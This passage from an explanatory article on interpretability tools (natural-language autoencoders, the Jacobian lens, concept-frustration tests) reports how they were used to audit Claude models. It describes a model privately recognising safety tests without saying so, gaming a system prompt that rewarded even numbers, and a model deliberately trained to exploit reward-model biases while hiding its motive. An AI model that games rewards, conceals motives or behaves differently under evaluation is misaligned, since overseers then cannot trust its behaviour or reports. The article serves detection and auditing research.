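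$$\pi(t \mid x) \propto \pi_0(t \mid x)\, e^{-\|x - g(t)\|^2 / \beta}$$

This has the same form as Bayes' rule for the SAE. The starting verbalizer acts as the prior, so the method favours descriptions that a model trained on summaries would write. An NLA therefore depends on examples of what a description should look like, though it needs no labels for particular concepts. Its outputs kept the summaries' style of short paragraphs with bold headings.

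The other constraint is that a description must have fewer than 500 tokens. The activations come from longer texts, so the verbalizer cannot copy them in full. The limit resembles sparsity in that only a few statements fit, but the reconstructor combines them using what it has learned about language rather than by adding them. In principle, a description can therefore express who is deceiving whom, which a list of active concepts cannot.

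A different translator, the Jacobian lens, uses a linear map. A Jacobian is a matrix of slopes that measures how small changes in an activation affect later activity. The lens averages these matrices over many positions in text and uses the average to read out a layer's concepts as tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by fitting separate matrices to clusters of activations and discarding the clusters that gave poor readings. The result is still one linear map per layer. It is less able than an NLA to produce a made-up explanation, but it can't produce a sentence about how the concepts relate.

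### How far to trust the descriptions

To check whether the descriptions relied on a private code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased them, shuffled their points or translated them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

However, the descriptions contain false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which further training did not reduce. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Broad themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. The descriptions are therefore less reliable for questions about who did what to whom, which depend on details.

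The training objective helps explain the errors. Deleting true claims from a description hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but deleting false claims related to the topic hurt it more than deleting unrelated false ones. A false claim about the right topic still helps the reconstructor find the right region of activation space, so training can reward it.

Because of these errors, the researchers used other methods to test the main hypotheses they drew from the descriptions. Most of the following cases concern Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

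| Behaviour | What the descriptions suggested | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| An early version answered English prompts in Russian and other languages | The model represented the user as a native speaker of that language | Researchers found training examples with translated prompts and untranslated answers |
| The model reported 491 after a rigged tool returned 492 | It had already calculated 491 and relied on that answer | A circuit analysis using SAE latents showed a stronger influence from the earlier answer |
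| Asked for an odd number, the model gave an even one | It recognised that the system prompt rewarded even numbers | Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steering with the difference produced more odd numbers |
| The model ended a couplet with "rabbit" | It had planned the rhyme at the end of the previous line | The same kind of edit, from rabbit to mouse, changed the rhyme about half the time |

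The first case is the strongest because it led people to an error in the training data that they could inspect. The steering results show that the descriptions contain information that affects behaviour, but steering succeeded about half the time, which suggests that the descriptions capture only part of the plan.

Claims about what a model suspects are harder to verify. The researchers used NLAs to look for signs that Claude recognised a safety test without saying so. The descriptions referred to testing in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned it in writing. In ordinary coding sessions the rate was 4% (two of 50 transcripts), and both transcripts were about designing evaluations. The rate moved in the expected direction when the researchers steered the model towards or away from representing a test, and it stayed the same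 or fell when they made the prompts more realistic. On a test involving blackmail, however, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than the model's written remarks did, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each response. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing conditions but do not show how strongly a model suspects a test.

### An audit with a known answer

Another experiment used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. The model was first trained on invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, which score answers during training. It then learned to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why. An AI agent had to find the cause of this behaviour.

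Agents with an NLA could succeed without seeing any of the model's training data. SAEs did not reliably help. They had a latent for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected this habit to the others. The NLA had one advantage in this comparison, since its two parts started as copies of the altered model and so already contained some knowledge of the documents, whereas the SAEs learned only from activations on general text.

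The NLA helped agents explain the strange habits but did not help them find significantly more of them. Explanations from an NLA trained on a later layer included specific biases but never the general idea, so the choice of layer can determine whether an audit succeeds.

### Labels and discovery

These results give some support to the view that constraints need to be combined with labels or interventions. Sparsity or smoothness alone does not specify which concept a person means or test whether the network uses it. Labelled examples specify the concept, and interventions test whether the network uses it.

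The opposing argument is that people can use labels to find only what they already know to look for. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by distance from the North and South Poles. On the Earth's surface, moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other. But if the traveller dives into the ocean, both distances shrink. The two known concepts now seem to contradict each other, because the traveller has no concept of depth.

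The paper turns this into a test. For two labelled concepts $a$ and $b$ and an unlabelled SAE direction $u$, there is a contradiction if

$$\mathrm{sign}\big(s(a,b)\big) \ne \mathrm{sign}\big(s(a,u)\, s(b,u)\big)$$

where $s$ is a measure of similarity. In the example, all three similarities are negative, so the left side is negative and the right side is positive. In 50 simulations, the test distinguished a round Earth from a flat one, but only when the similarity gave more weight to directions that affected the prediction task. Ordinary cosine similarity did not reveal the difference.

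The method combines labels with unsupervised parts, but it can detect only some missing concepts. In the flat-Earth simulation, the test missed depth, which affected the task but caused no contradiction because it was unrelated to the two known distances.

The same choice arises for translators. *LatentQA* trains a language model on automatically generated questions and answers about activations, so that people can ask directly about a property they care about. But when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained question-answering translators of this kind, rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10%, and some answers were confidently made up. A question such as "Does the model think the user is Russian?" also suggests its own answer. An NLA receives no such hint, so an unprompted mention of Russian is better evidence, and few people would have thought to ask about it.

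In the audit of the altered model, how much an NLA helped depended on what the agent already suspected. When the agent could search all the training data, it mostly looked in the later stages, where it expected the problem to be, and an NLA improved its chances of finding the problem. The NLA gave no benefit when the agent could search only the early text, because the agent often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately.
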